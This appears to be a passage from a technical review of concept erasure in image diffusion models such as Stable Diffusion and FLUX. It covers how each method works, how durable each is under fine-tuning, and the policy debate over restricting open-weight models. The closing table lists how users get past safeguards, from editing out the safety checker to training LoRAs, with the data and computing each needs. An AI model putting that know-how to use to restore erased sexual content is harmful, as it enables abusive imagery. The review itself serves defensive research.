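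Subtracting γ steers the picture away from whatever the list would add. The weight μ is set separately for each number in the latent. It is zero where the prompt's estimate exceeds the list's by a set threshold, and elsewhere it grows with the gap between the two, up to 1. (The published formula has "max" where this cap requires "min", but the paper's text describes a cap.) The program can also skip the subtraction in the first few steps, so that the picture keeps its layout and loses only details. When prompts asked for nudity, a medium setting tended to add a bikini, and stronger settings tended to add something closer to a dress.

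To test the method, Schramowski and colleagues built I2P, a collection of prompts that many later papers use. They searched the Lexica gallery for 26 keywords and took the prompts behind the top 250 pictures for each. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Only 1.5 per cent of the prompts contained toxic language, so blocking toxic words would have stopped few of them.

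The researchers generated ten pictures from each prompt and ran them through two classifiers. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate pictures 39 per cent of the time, and the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion reduced this to 9 per cent. On the sexual prompts, the rate fell from 35 to 6 per cent. Many of the pictures still flagged may have been harmless, because the classifiers' false alarm rate was about as high as these reduced rates. The strongest setting worsened the standard measure of image quality from 14.4 to 18.8 (lower is better), but about 64 per cent of people in a user study rated its pictures at least as good as the originals.

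None of this changes the weights, so a user who deletes γ gets the original model back. Schramowski and colleagues also warned that someone could reverse the sign of the guidance to make a program that produces mainly inappropriate pictures.

The method works only if the model has learned the unwanted content, because otherwise the list would produce no useful estimate to steer away from. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advised against removing all such images from the training data. Their advice makes sense for a hosted service, whose operator controls the sampling program. For an open-weight model, following it leaves the unwanted content in the weights, suppressed only by a sampling term that anyone can delete.

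### Training the steering into the weights

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (its method is called Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD) moves the steering from the sampling program into the denoiser. The researchers start from the pictures they want the edited model to produce. If P_*(x) is the probability that the original model produces picture x, and P_*(c | x) is the probability that x shows the concept c, the edited model should follow

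$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_*(x)}{P_*(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The exponent η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose two pictures were equally likely before erasure, and the first has a 0.9 chance of showing nudity while the second has a 0.01 chance. Erasure makes the second picture 90 times as likely as the first with η = 1, and 8,100 times as likely with η = 2.

A denoiser doesn't output probabilities of whole pictures, so the researchers convert this goal into noise estimates. By Bayes' rule, P(c | x) equals P(x | c)P(c)/P(x). Taking logarithms, and then the gradient with respect to x, removes P(c), which doesn't depend on the picture:

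$$\nabla \log P_\theta(x) = \nabla \log P_*(x) - \eta\,[\,\nabla \log P_*(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_*(x)\,]$$

Each gradient is the direction in which a picture becomes more probable, and a noise estimate gives the same direction apart from a scaling factor. Replacing the gradients with noise estimates therefore gives a target for training:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_*(z_t) - \eta\,[\,\epsilon_*(z_t, c) - \epsilon_*(z_t)\,]$$

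The left side is the edited model's estimate when the prompt names the concept. The first term on the right is the original model's estimate with a blank prompt, and the bracket is the difference that the concept makes. If the original model's estimate for one number in the latent is 0.30 with a blank prompt and 0.50 with "nudity", the concept adds 0.20, so the target is 0.10 with η = 1 and −0.30 with η = 3. This is the guidance formula with s = −η, but the program now uses it to train the weights.

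Training requires only the concept's name, with no pictures. The program keeps one copy of the model frozen and trains another. At each step, the copy being trained partly denoises a latent for the concept. The frozen copy then estimates the noise in that latent with and without the concept's name, and the program adjusts the copy being trained towards the target. The researchers repeated this step 1,000 times.

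When someone later uses the edited model, ordinary guidance strengthens the effect. If the blank-prompt estimate has stayed the same, putting the target into the guidance formula gives

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_*(z_t) - s\eta\,[\,\epsilon_*(z_t, c) - \epsilon_*(z_t)\,]$$

With s = 7.5 and η = 1, a prompt asking for nudity pushes each step away from nudity by 7.5 times the difference the word made before the erasure.

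### Which layers to change

The result depends on which layers the developer trains. The prompt enters the denoiser through the cross-attention layers, so changing only those (ESD-x) suppresses a concept mainly when the prompt names it. This suits erasing an artist's style. In one study, 13 participants rated how likely a picture was to be by a given artist, on a scale from 1 to 5. Genuine works averaged 3.85, Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21, and pictures from models with the artist erased 1.12.

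Nudity often appears without being requested, as the I2P prompts show. To erase it, the researchers therefore trained every layer of the denoiser except cross-attention (ESD-u), which suppresses the concept whatever the prompt. They then generated one picture from each of the 4,703 I2P prompts. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It found them in 417 pictures from version 2.0, which was trained on filtered data (48 per cent fewer), and in 134 from the edited version 1.4 (83 per cent fewer).

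Erasure did better on this test with a tiny fraction of the resources, although version 2.0's new text encoder may also have affected its result. The researchers wrote that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Users cannot circumvent it by deleting code, but Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *Erased but Recoverable* that fine-tuning can bring erased concepts back.

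Stronger erasure does more damage to other concepts. Raising η from 1 to 10 increased the reduction in nudity from 83 to 92 per cent, but the loss of accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects rose from 7 to 34 per cent. The researchers also erased ten kinds of object, one at a time. On average, a classifier's recognition rate fell from 78.2 per cent to 12.6 per cent for the erased object and to 63.2 per cent for the other nine. Some erasures were superficial. With "church" erased, the model still produced recognisable churches 54 per cent of the time, and in some of them only the crosses were missing.

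### Calculating the new weights

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces UCE, a method that erases a concept without further training. In each cross-attention layer, UCE changes the two matrices that convert a word's vector c into a key, W_k c, and a value, W_v c. The key determines which parts of the picture draw on the word, and the value determines what those parts receive. Because each conversion is a single matrix multiplication, UCE can find the new matrices by least squares, the same kind of calculation that fits a line to points.

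The developer makes a list E of concepts to erase and a list P of concepts to keep. Each erased concept c_i gets a new output v_i*. For an artist this can be the old output for "art", and for nudity the old output for a blank prompt. The new matrix W should come as close as possible to meeting both demands:

$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{old}\, c_j \rVert^2$$

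The first sum is the error in redirecting the erased concepts, and the second is the change in the outputs of the kept ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{P} W_{old}\, c_j c_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

An example with vectors of two numbers shows what this does to a concept on neither list. Let the old matrix be the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. The developer wants to send (1, 0) to zero and keep (0.6, 0.8) where it is. Exactly one matrix does both:

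$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now take a neighbouring concept, (0.8, 0.6), which the developer didn't list. The new matrix moves it to (0.45, 0.6). The reason is that the neighbour is partly made of the erased concept:

$$(0.8,\ 0.6) = 0.35 \times (1,\ 0) + 0.75 \times (0.6,\ 0.8)$$

The edit deletes the part of the neighbouring concept that it shares with the erased concept and leaves the part it shares with the kept concept, so the neighbour becomes a weaker version of the kept concept. For example, if the erased concept were "nudity" and the kept concept were "person", the neighbour might be "swimmer", and a prompt for a swimmer would then act like a weak prompt for a person.

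Adding the neighbour to the list of kept concepts doesn't fully solve the problem. A matrix of this size can't satisfy all three constraints exactly, so least squares gives a compromise. The erased vector maps to about (0.07, 0), the first kept vector to (0.76, 0.8) and the neighbour to (0.59, 0.6). A little of the erased concept remains, and both of the others shift. Real word vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 numbers, so the matrix can satisfy many more constraints at once, but a developer also has far more concepts to protect.

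The calculation usually includes a third term, λ‖W − W_old‖², which discourages any change to the matrix. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which extends UCE with repeated updates that leave many of the new matrix's entries at zero, explains that this term also guarantees that the inverse in the formula exists. Without the term, the formula fails whenever the two lists contain too few independent vectors. However, the term also partly preserves the concept that the developer wants to erase. In the two-number example, with only the first two demands, setting λ to 0.5, as *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) did when running UCE, would send (1, 0) to about (0.40, 0) instead of zero.

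UCE takes less than a minute and outperformed ESD on the ten objects. Recognition of the erased object fell to 2.6 per cent, while recognition of the others stayed at 79.8 per cent. UCE was weaker on nudity, reducing it by 49 per cent on the I2P prompts, compared with 64 per cent for ESD-u. The earlier paper had reported 83 per cent for ESD-u on the same prompts, so these percentages evidently vary with the details of the test.

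Gandikota and colleagues also tried erasing many artists at once. Image quality was maintained with up to 100 artists erased but fell sharply at 500, even though the other artists on their list of 1,000 were marked as concepts to keep. To limit non-consensual intimate imagery, a developer could erase the names of some celebrities this way, but not of everyone whom someone might want to depict, and the model would not have learned most victims' names in the first place.

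### Attention and adversarial training

*Forget-Me-Not* (2023) trains the cross-attention layers until the attention scores between parts of the picture and the concept's name are low, so that the name has little influence on the picture. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for erasure methods, notes that this method, unlike UCE, needs no replacement concept. According to *FlowErase-RL* (2026), however, it works only for names that the text encoder treats as a single unit, which excludes many people's full names.

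*MACE* (2024) is a method for erasing many concepts together. It adjusts the cross-attention matrices with a direct calculation, much as UCE does, then trains a separate LoRA for each concept and combines the LoRAs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that MACE can remove up to 100 concepts.

All these methods start from particular words, and a user may find other words that still produce the concept. AdvUnlearn, the method in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), repeatedly searches during training for altered prompts that bring the concept back, then changes the weights so that those prompts fail. This alone made the model noticeably worse at ordinary pictures, so the method also penalizes changes in the model's response to a set of harmless prompts.

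They got the best results by training the text encoder instead of the denoiser. The resulting encoder also works, without retraining, in other image models that use the same type of encoder. That is convenient for developers, but it also lets a user easily undo the erasure on a home computer by putting the ordinary encoder back, as with Safe-CLIP.

### Damage to neighbouring concepts

The two-number example suggests that erasure should mostly harm concepts that resemble the erased one, and measurements on real models largely support this. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) erased objects one at a time and found that the damage was mainly limited to related objects, although a few objects were damaged no matter which object was erased.

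*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) measured how erasing an artist's style affected five other styles and five objects. The unedited model failed to produce the other styles 6.2 per cent of the time. This rose to 37.0 per cent after erasure with ESD and 27.2 per cent with AdvUnlearn, while failures on objects stayed at 0.7 per cent for both. UCE did less harm to the other styles, with a failure rate of 12.8 per cent, but it removed the target style from only 43.5 per cent of the pictures.

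Amara, Humayun and colleagues found a similar trade-off in *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025). They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then asked for images of similar concepts, such as a tiger after erasing "cat". The table shows how often, in per cent, CLIP recognised the requested subject or style. A good method would score low in the columns for erased concepts and close to the original model in the others.

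| | Erased objects | Similar objects | Erased artists | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |

AdvUnlearn erased concepts most thoroughly but lost more than half of its ability to imitate similar artists. UCE preserved neighbouring concepts but left the erased object recognisable in two out of five pictures, compared with 2.6 per cent in its developers' test. Amara and colleagues used different concepts and a range of simple and elaborate prompts, which probably made their test harder. They concluded that models with erased concepts were not yet ready for deployment.

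Erasing a concept can damage other concepts while leaving specific examples of the erased one intact. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six methods with 5,056 prompts about everyday objects, some with added details such as "small red wooden car". On average, recognition of the erased objects fell from about 92 per cent to between 23 and 35 per cent. Recognition of everything else fell from about 92 per cent to between 53 and 68 per cent, with UCE again doing the least harm. Models often still drew members of an erased category, such as a car after "vehicle" was erased. In six categories, requests for a specific member still produced the erased category more than 80 per cent of the time.

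Saha and colleagues report much larger losses than the near-zero effect on unrelated objects in the artist test. One likely reason is that their prompts share many words. Erasing "red car" damaged "red bus", and their set is full of colours, sizes and materials, so many prompts overlap in this way. They also found that details of an erased object could appear on another object. One model that could no longer draw a blue couch coloured the potted plant blue.

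General measures of quality can miss these side effects. ESD-u with η = 1 scored slightly better than the unedited model on pictures of everyday scenes (13.7 against 14.5, where lower is better), because most such scenes are far from nudity. Erasing nudity is more likely to harm pictures close to it, probably those of swimmers, bathers and medical subjects, but the tests of neighbouring concepts described here mostly use animals, household objects and painters. A developer who erases nudity therefore knows less about the side effects than the detailed tables suggest.

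Preserving other concepts is difficult partly because most erasure methods, as *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) notes, penalize harm to them but don't rule it out. In UCE, for example, the list of kept concepts only increases the penalty for certain errors.

### FLUX and other newer models

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 differ from the models these erasure methods were designed for. Their denoisers are transformers, the type of network behind most language models, instead of the older U-Net. They also learn by flow matching, in which the network estimates the straight path from pure noise to the finished latent instead of the added noise. *FlowErase-OPD* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that these changes make the older methods less effective.

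Several methods from 2025 and 2026 target the newer design. *GEM* (2026), a method for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, describes EraseAnything (2025) as the first to train a model of this type away from a concept with guidance from the original model. EraseAnything stores its changes in LoRAs. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) corrects the sampling path at each step without changing the weights. FlowErase-RL uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates pictures and a program rewards good ones. For nudity, the reward combines a nudity detector's output with a CLIP score for how well the picture fits a harmless version of the prompt. FlowErase-OPD trains a single LoRA to imitate 12 such models, each with one concept erased.

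Sun and colleagues tested them on FLUX.1 Schnell with the I2P prompts and counted the exposed body parts that a detector found.

| | Where the change is made | Exposed body parts |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 602 |
| ESD | Weights | 419 |
| EraseAnything | LoRA | 360 |
| Differential Vector Erasure | Sampling program | 201 |
| FlowErase-RL | Weights, by reward | 53 |
| FlowErase-OPD (12 concepts at once) | LoRA | 66 |

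ESD removed only 30 per cent of the detections here, far less than on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The counts overstate how much nudity there was, since 369 of the 602 detections were armpits and bellies. Sun and colleagues also developed the two methods with the best results, but the detector that supplied the reward was different from the one that counted body parts, so the model can't simply have learned to fool the detector used for the count.

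Comparisons by rival developers need some caution. *FlowErase-RL* reports that after Differential Vector Erasure removed one object, FLUX.1 Schnell could produce other objects only 19 per cent of the time. The rival method's own paper reports between 61 and 86 per cent accuracy on the remaining objects, but it used the related model FLUX.1-dev and erased three objects at once. The newer architecture of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 doesn't seem to be an obstacle to erasure in itself. The method in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* removed its targets from 93.2 per cent of FLUX's pictures and 96.8 per cent of Stable Diffusion 3's, but only 74.6 per cent of SDXL's.

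Some of these newer methods lose erasure's main advantage over filters, which is that it is harder to remove. Anyone can delete a correction in the sampling program or a separate LoRA. Sun and colleagues recover the original model during training by switching the LoRA off. To prevent removal, a developer would have to add the LoRA's weights to the main weights and publish only the result.

Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this weakness in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*. In FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and similar models, the text encoder's output passes through a small layer before reaching the rest of the network. The researchers train a replacement for this layer that does the same job but splits the signal into many separate features, then disable the features that respond to the unwanted concept. They call the result "non-removable even under white-box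 access", meaning that even someone who has all the weights cannot remove it.

A user can't delete that layer, because the model can't process prompts without it. But anyone with a copy of the original model can copy the old layer back. The original weights of FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are already public, as are those of every Stable Diffusion and FLUX model in these experiments. Erasure can therefore restrict a model's users only if the developer does it before the first release.

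## Does an erased concept stay erased once others have the weights?

An erased concept often doesn't stay erased. With most erasure methods, further training on harmless pictures brings at least part of the concept back, even if none of the pictures show it. People download open-weight models largely to fine-tune them, so a user can undo an erasure without knowing there was one. Several research groups have built erasure methods meant to last. Some have held up well, but mostly in short tests on old versions of Stable Diffusion.

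### Suppressed or removed

After a developer erases "dog" from a model, its weights may still contain the information needed to draw one, even if a prompt for a dog produces an empty lawn. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that such a picture doesn't show that the concept is gone, since a diffusion model also produces a coherent picture when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters. The edit may only have stopped the word "dog" from triggering the concept. If the edit had removed the concept, the model couldn't produce it from any input.

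Ordinary prompts fail in both cases, so they can't be used to distinguish them. Lu and colleagues therefore tried other ways to reach the erased knowledge in edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten kinds of object and three art styles. Unusual prompts and other inputs recovered many of the erased concepts, as did visual cues, such as a picture that the original model began and the edited model finished. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept, in per cent.

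| | Ordinary prompts | Unusual inputs | Visual cues | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

UCE and ESD-u, described in the previous section, evidently suppress a concept much more than they remove it. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the concept, came closest to removing it but also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. STEREO is designed to withstand unusual prompts but did much worse when tested with visual cues, so passing one kind of test doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone.

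Fine-tuning can also show whether an erased concept is still in the weights. If the concept returns after training on pictures that don't contain it, it must have been there all along. Recovery after training on pictures of the concept is weaker evidence, because the model may have learned it afresh, as Stable Diffusion did with a Pokémon it had not been trained on.

### Trout, roses and the return of the car

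Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this in *Unstable Unlearning* (2024). They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the edited models, generally for 1,000 steps, on pictures that left out the erased concept. After erasing 100 celebrities, they trained on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. After erasing cars, ships and birds, they trained on a small set of pictures of other subjects, such as trout, bees and roses. They also erased violence, hate, self-harm and harassment together, then trained on material from harmless prompts. The table shows how often the erased concept still appeared with four of the methods, in per cent, before and after fine-tuning.

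| | Celebrities | Objects | Violence, hate, self-harm, harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

Fine-tuning reversed ESD almost completely for celebrities and objects. It barely changed UCE's results, but in the last column there was little to reverse, because two-thirds of UCE's pictures were still unsafe before fine-tuning. Recovery was weaker for the film character Iron Man, who went from 0 to 10 per cent with ESD and from 0 to 37 per cent with EraseDiff. When Suriyakumar and colleagues erased only ten celebrities with MACE, just 20 steps of fine-tuning started to bring them back.

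Some erased objects even appeared in response to prompts that didn't mention them. For example, one model produced a car from a prompt for an aeroplane. This happened on fewer than 1 per cent of prompts, but it means a user could get erased content without asking for it.

The celebrity result should be interpreted with some caution, because pictures of other celebrities are related to the ones erased. Fine-tuning on landscapes might recover fewer faces. This objection applies less to the object result, since a trout has little in common with a car.

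### Why unrelated pictures can restore a concept

In the two-number example used earlier for UCE, erasing the concept (1, 0) also moved its neighbour from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.45, 0.6). Suppose a user now fine-tunes on pictures of the neighbour until the model handles it as it did before the edit. The smallest change to the matrix that achieves this gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.28 & 0.96 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

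This matrix sends the erased concept to (0.28, 0), which restores 28 per cent of it even though the user never trained on it. If the user also trains on the kept concept until both trained concepts come out exactly right, the matrix must equal the original, and the erased concept returns in full. Real layers have far more numbers, so training on a few pictures won't force a full return, but repairing the damage that an edit did to nearby concepts can still reverse part of the edit.

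Suriyakumar and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified denoiser that consists of a single matrix. They treat the erased concept as a set of directions C, and assume that the edit has set the weights there to zero. During fine-tuning, the part of the gradient that falls in those directions satisfies

$$\lVert P_C \nabla L_t \rVert \;\geq\; 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

P_C picks out the part in C, α_t falls as the noise in the training picture increases, and γ is the smallest overlap between C and any direction in which the new pictures push the weights. They conclude that any overlap makes some recovery inevitable. But if even one of those directions has nothing to do with the concept, γ is zero and the bound doesn't guarantee any recovery. The proof also assumes a linear denoiser, which real ones aren't, so the experiments are better evidence.

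The repair account may also explain why UCE resisted fine-tuning, since UCE harms neighbouring concepts less than most methods do and so leaves less to repair. Suriyakumar and colleagues conjecture instead that UCE lasts because it maps a name directly onto a more general term, such as "a person". Their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Persistence as a third test

Li and colleagues argue in *Erased but Recoverable* that developers have judged erasure only by effectiveness, or how reliably the model fails to produce the concept, and retained quality, or how well it still produces everything else. They add a third test, erasure persistence, which is how far the concept stays suppressed after someone fine-tunes the model.

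To measure it, they erased guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned each edited model for 200 steps on four pictures of a particular dog to teach it to draw that dog. The table gives their results for DreamBooth, a popular way of teaching a model a new subject, as the percentage of ordinary test prompts that produced the erased concept before and after fine-tuning. It includes two methods designed to make erasure last. SHACE is Li and colleagues' own, and ResAlign comes from *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025).

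| | Guns | Nudity | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 → 24 | 44 → 50 | 2 → 8 |
| UCE | 8 → 10 | 28 → 54 | 2 → 2 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26 → 30 | 52 → 83 | 32 → 40 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 → 14 | 2 → 30 | 2 → 8 |
| ResAlign | 4 → 8 | 12 → 14 | 8 → 10 |
| SHACE | 0 → 6 | 2 → 6 | 0 → 4 |

How well a method erased a concept at first did not reliably predict how well the erasure lasted. Co-Erasing, which learns from example pictures as well as text, initially matched SHACE on nudity but then let through five times as much. UCE had been durable in the earlier experiments, but its rate on nudity, which Suriyakumar and colleagues had not tested, nearly doubled.

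Small differences in the table mean little. All the rates for guns and Van Gogh are multiples of two, which would fit a set of about 50 prompts, so a rise of six points may be three pictures. The nudity detector also counted bare feet, bellies and armpits as nudity. With a different fine-tuning method, ESD's nudity rate fell by ten points instead of rising.

SHACE scored about as well as the other methods on retained quality for pictures of everyday scenes. A model edited with SHACE could also still learn new subjects. After DreamBooth training, its pictures of the dog resembled the reference pictures about as closely as the unedited model's did. This matters because a developer could make erasure last by destroying the model's ability to learn anything, but few people would want such a model.

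### Heads that change little

Li and colleagues explain recovery through attention heads, the small units that work side by side within each attention layer. They fine-tuned the original model on five subjects, including a dog and a backpack, and recorded how each head's output changed. For each head they found the eight main directions of its output before training (U₀) and after (U), and compared them:

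$$\text{Sim} = \frac{\lVert U_0^{T} U \rVert_F^2}{8}$$

The result is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they are entirely at right angles. Li and colleagues combined this with a measure of how much the output's strength changed, and called the heads that changed least "stable". After they fine-tuned models with an erased concept, the stable heads' outputs were closer to the original model's than other heads' outputs were. They infer that an erasure stored in stable heads is easily lost, because fine-tuning tends to return those heads to their old behaviour.

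SHACE therefore freezes the 30 most stable heads and trains the rest with a target much like ESD's. Freezing clearly helped. After DreamBooth, the rate for guns rose from 0 to 34 per cent without freezing, compared with 6 per cent with it. But freezing 30 random heads gave 4 per cent, as did freezing the 30 least stable.

Choosing stable heads seems to have made the erasure stronger to begin with but done little to make it last. On prompts optimised to bring the concept back, it returned 10 per cent of the time before fine-tuning with stable heads, 34 per cent with random heads and 28 per cent with the least stable. After fine-tuning, the rates were 16, 42 and 38 per cent, which are similar increases of 6, 8 and 10 points. The distance measurements are also ambiguous, since a head may be close to its original state because erasure hardly moved it.

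Li and colleagues tested SHACE only against accidental recovery. The erasure lasted when they fine-tuned on a person or a vase instead of a dog, tried two fine-tuning methods they had not used to choose the heads, or extended training to 600 steps. The rate for guns never exceeded 8 per cent on ordinary prompts. They say that neither SHACE nor similar methods can guarantee protection against a user who trains on the erased concept itself.

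### Rehearsing the fine-tuning

ResAlign takes a more direct approach, in which the developer simulates fine-tuning during erasure and penalises whatever comes back. It searches for weights θ that minimise

$$L_{harm}(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\,[\,L_{harm}(\theta_{FT}) - L_{harm}(\theta)\,]$$

L_harm is low when the denoiser does badly on sexual pictures, and R measures how far the denoiser's response to harmless prompts has drifted from the original model's. θ_FT is the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning, so the bracket measures how much ability that round restores. The simulations last 5 to 30 steps and vary in their pictures and settings.

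Calculating how each change to θ affects θ_FT would normally require tracing every step of the simulated fine-tuning. ResAlign avoids this by treating the fine-tuned weights as a compromise between fitting the new pictures and staying near the starting weights. The effect can then be estimated from the final weights alone, and the whole procedure takes about an hour on one graphics processor.

Their main test was whether fine-tuning could accidentally bring back an erased concept. They erased sexual content from Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuned the model for 200 steps on one of two harmless collections, and counted nudity in the pictures it generated from the sexual I2P prompts. The unedited model's nudity rate was 36.0 per cent.

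| | Before | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

AdvUnlearn, the method trained to withstand altered prompts, lost most of its effect after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, a set of pictures that people made with Stable Diffusion. Resistance to altered prompts evidently does not protect against fine-tuning. All the erasure methods in the study did worse after training on DiffusionDB. This fits the repair account, since pictures from the original model should pull the weights back towards it, but the study did not test that explanation.

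Most of ResAlign's advantage came from varying the fine-tuning it simulated. With a fixed simulation, the nudity rate after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ was 18.3 per cent. Varying the pictures cut this to 3.2 per cent, and varying the training settings as well cut it to 1.9 per cent. The protection may therefore be weaker against fine-tuning unlike any it simulated.

The developers also mixed explicit pictures into the fine-tuning data, which is closer to a deliberate attempt to recover the erased content. Once these pictures made up a fifth of the data, models edited with most other methods were approaching the unedited model's rate. ResAlign's rate also rose but stayed well below theirs. The developers doubt that perfect resistance is possible, because an attacker can teach the model the erased content as a new subject, and diffusion models learn new subjects from very few pictures.

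### Deliberate relearning

Someone who wants to restore erased sexual content will fine-tune the model on sexual images. ResAlign's developers cite earlier work in which as few as 20 steps of such training largely undid existing erasure methods. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that such training also restored sexual content in models whose erasure was designed to withstand adversarial prompts.

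Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, designed a defence for this case. They start from ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5 and try to make it unable to learn a chosen concept, which they call immunisation. Training alternates between two tasks. One is normal training on harmless pictures, to preserve quality. The other uses pictures of the unwanted concept and minimises

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta - \epsilon \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_j \text{MSE}(z_j, n_j)$$

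The first term trains the denoiser to estimate the noise badly. By itself, this could spoil only the output and leave the concept intact inside the network, which would again only suppress the concept. The second term therefore pushes the signal z_j in each layer towards random noise n_j, so that less information about the concept remains for later training to use.

To test sexual content, Abdalla and colleagues split 40 pornographic pictures into one set for immunising the model and another for attacking it. They fine-tuned on the second set and checked the results after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps. A model erased with ESD quickly produced explicit content again, while the immunised one produced noise or failed pictures and could still learn a harmless subject. Kamachee and colleagues describe this as resisting up to 2,500 steps, but the test ended there, so the model might have resisted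 longer. The published evidence is a handful of sample pictures, with no count of how often the attack failed.

Immunisation worked less completely on art. A model erased with ESD could produce Van Gogh's style again within 100 training steps, while the immunised model blocked it entirely until about step 600. After that, the immunised model began to reproduce its training pictures, though it still couldn't paint a cat in the style. Abdalla and colleagues immunised against only one concept at a time, and warn that the model may get worse at generating harmless subjects that look like the unwanted one. For sexual content, this would presumably affect ordinary pictures of people.

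### How far to trust the defences

ResAlign has the best evidence against accidental recovery, because a rival team tested it and also found that it lasted. In Li and colleagues' experiments, its nudity rate on ordinary prompts stayed between 12 and 14 per cent with all three of their main fine-tuning methods. Most other results come from tests that the defence's own developers chose. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, introduces an attack that reverses existing methods and a defence that resists it better. A defence that passes such tests can still fail against an attack its developers didn't think of. ResAlign's developers report that it withstands attacks adapted to it, but outsiders have more reason to look for weaknesses.

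The experiments also used little fine-tuning. Training on four pictures for 200 steps resembles one person teaching a model to draw a pet, but not a community that trains on large collections and shares the result. Abdalla and colleagues' test ran for 2,500 steps, but it also used a small set of pictures. Nearly all the experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. ResAlign also worked on SDXL and two popular variants, with nudity at or below 9 per cent after harmless fine-tuning, but there are no comparable results for ResAlign, SHACE or GIFT on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3, whose denoisers work differently.

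Developers could run such tests before releasing a model. Kamachee and colleagues reviewed what the developers of ten popular open-weight video generators had reported about safety, and found that none mentioned testing their model under fine-tuning.

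## If a restriction can be undone, does it still reduce harm?

Sceptics about restricting open models argue that anyone can reverse a trained-in restriction, that everyone else can then use one person's LoRA, and that unrestricted models are already available. Supporters reply that requiring more skill, data or time deters some of the people who would misuse a model, and that a developer can at least avoid releasing a better tool than those already available.

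The two sides agree on most of the technical facts and differ mainly over how people respond when misuse takes more effort. In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) accept that users can undo both removable filters and data filtering, and that nobody can control a model after people download it. They still favour data filtering, and they want video tools to be made harder to misuse.

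### What each way round costs

The table compares ways of getting past a safeguard on a home computer, from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| What the user does | What it defeats | Images needed | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the code | Safety checker, steering during sampling | None | None beyond running the model |
| Downloads someone else's LoRA | Data filtering, concept erasure | None | None beyond running the model |
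| Makes a LoRA | Data filtering, concept erasure | 20 to 30 | About 15 minutes on a 24-gigabyte card |
| Fine-tunes on a wider collection | Data filtering, concept erasure | 1,000 in one test | Under an hour on a cheaply rented processor |
| Trains a new model | Everything | About 2.9 billion, counting repeats | About 200,000 processor hours |

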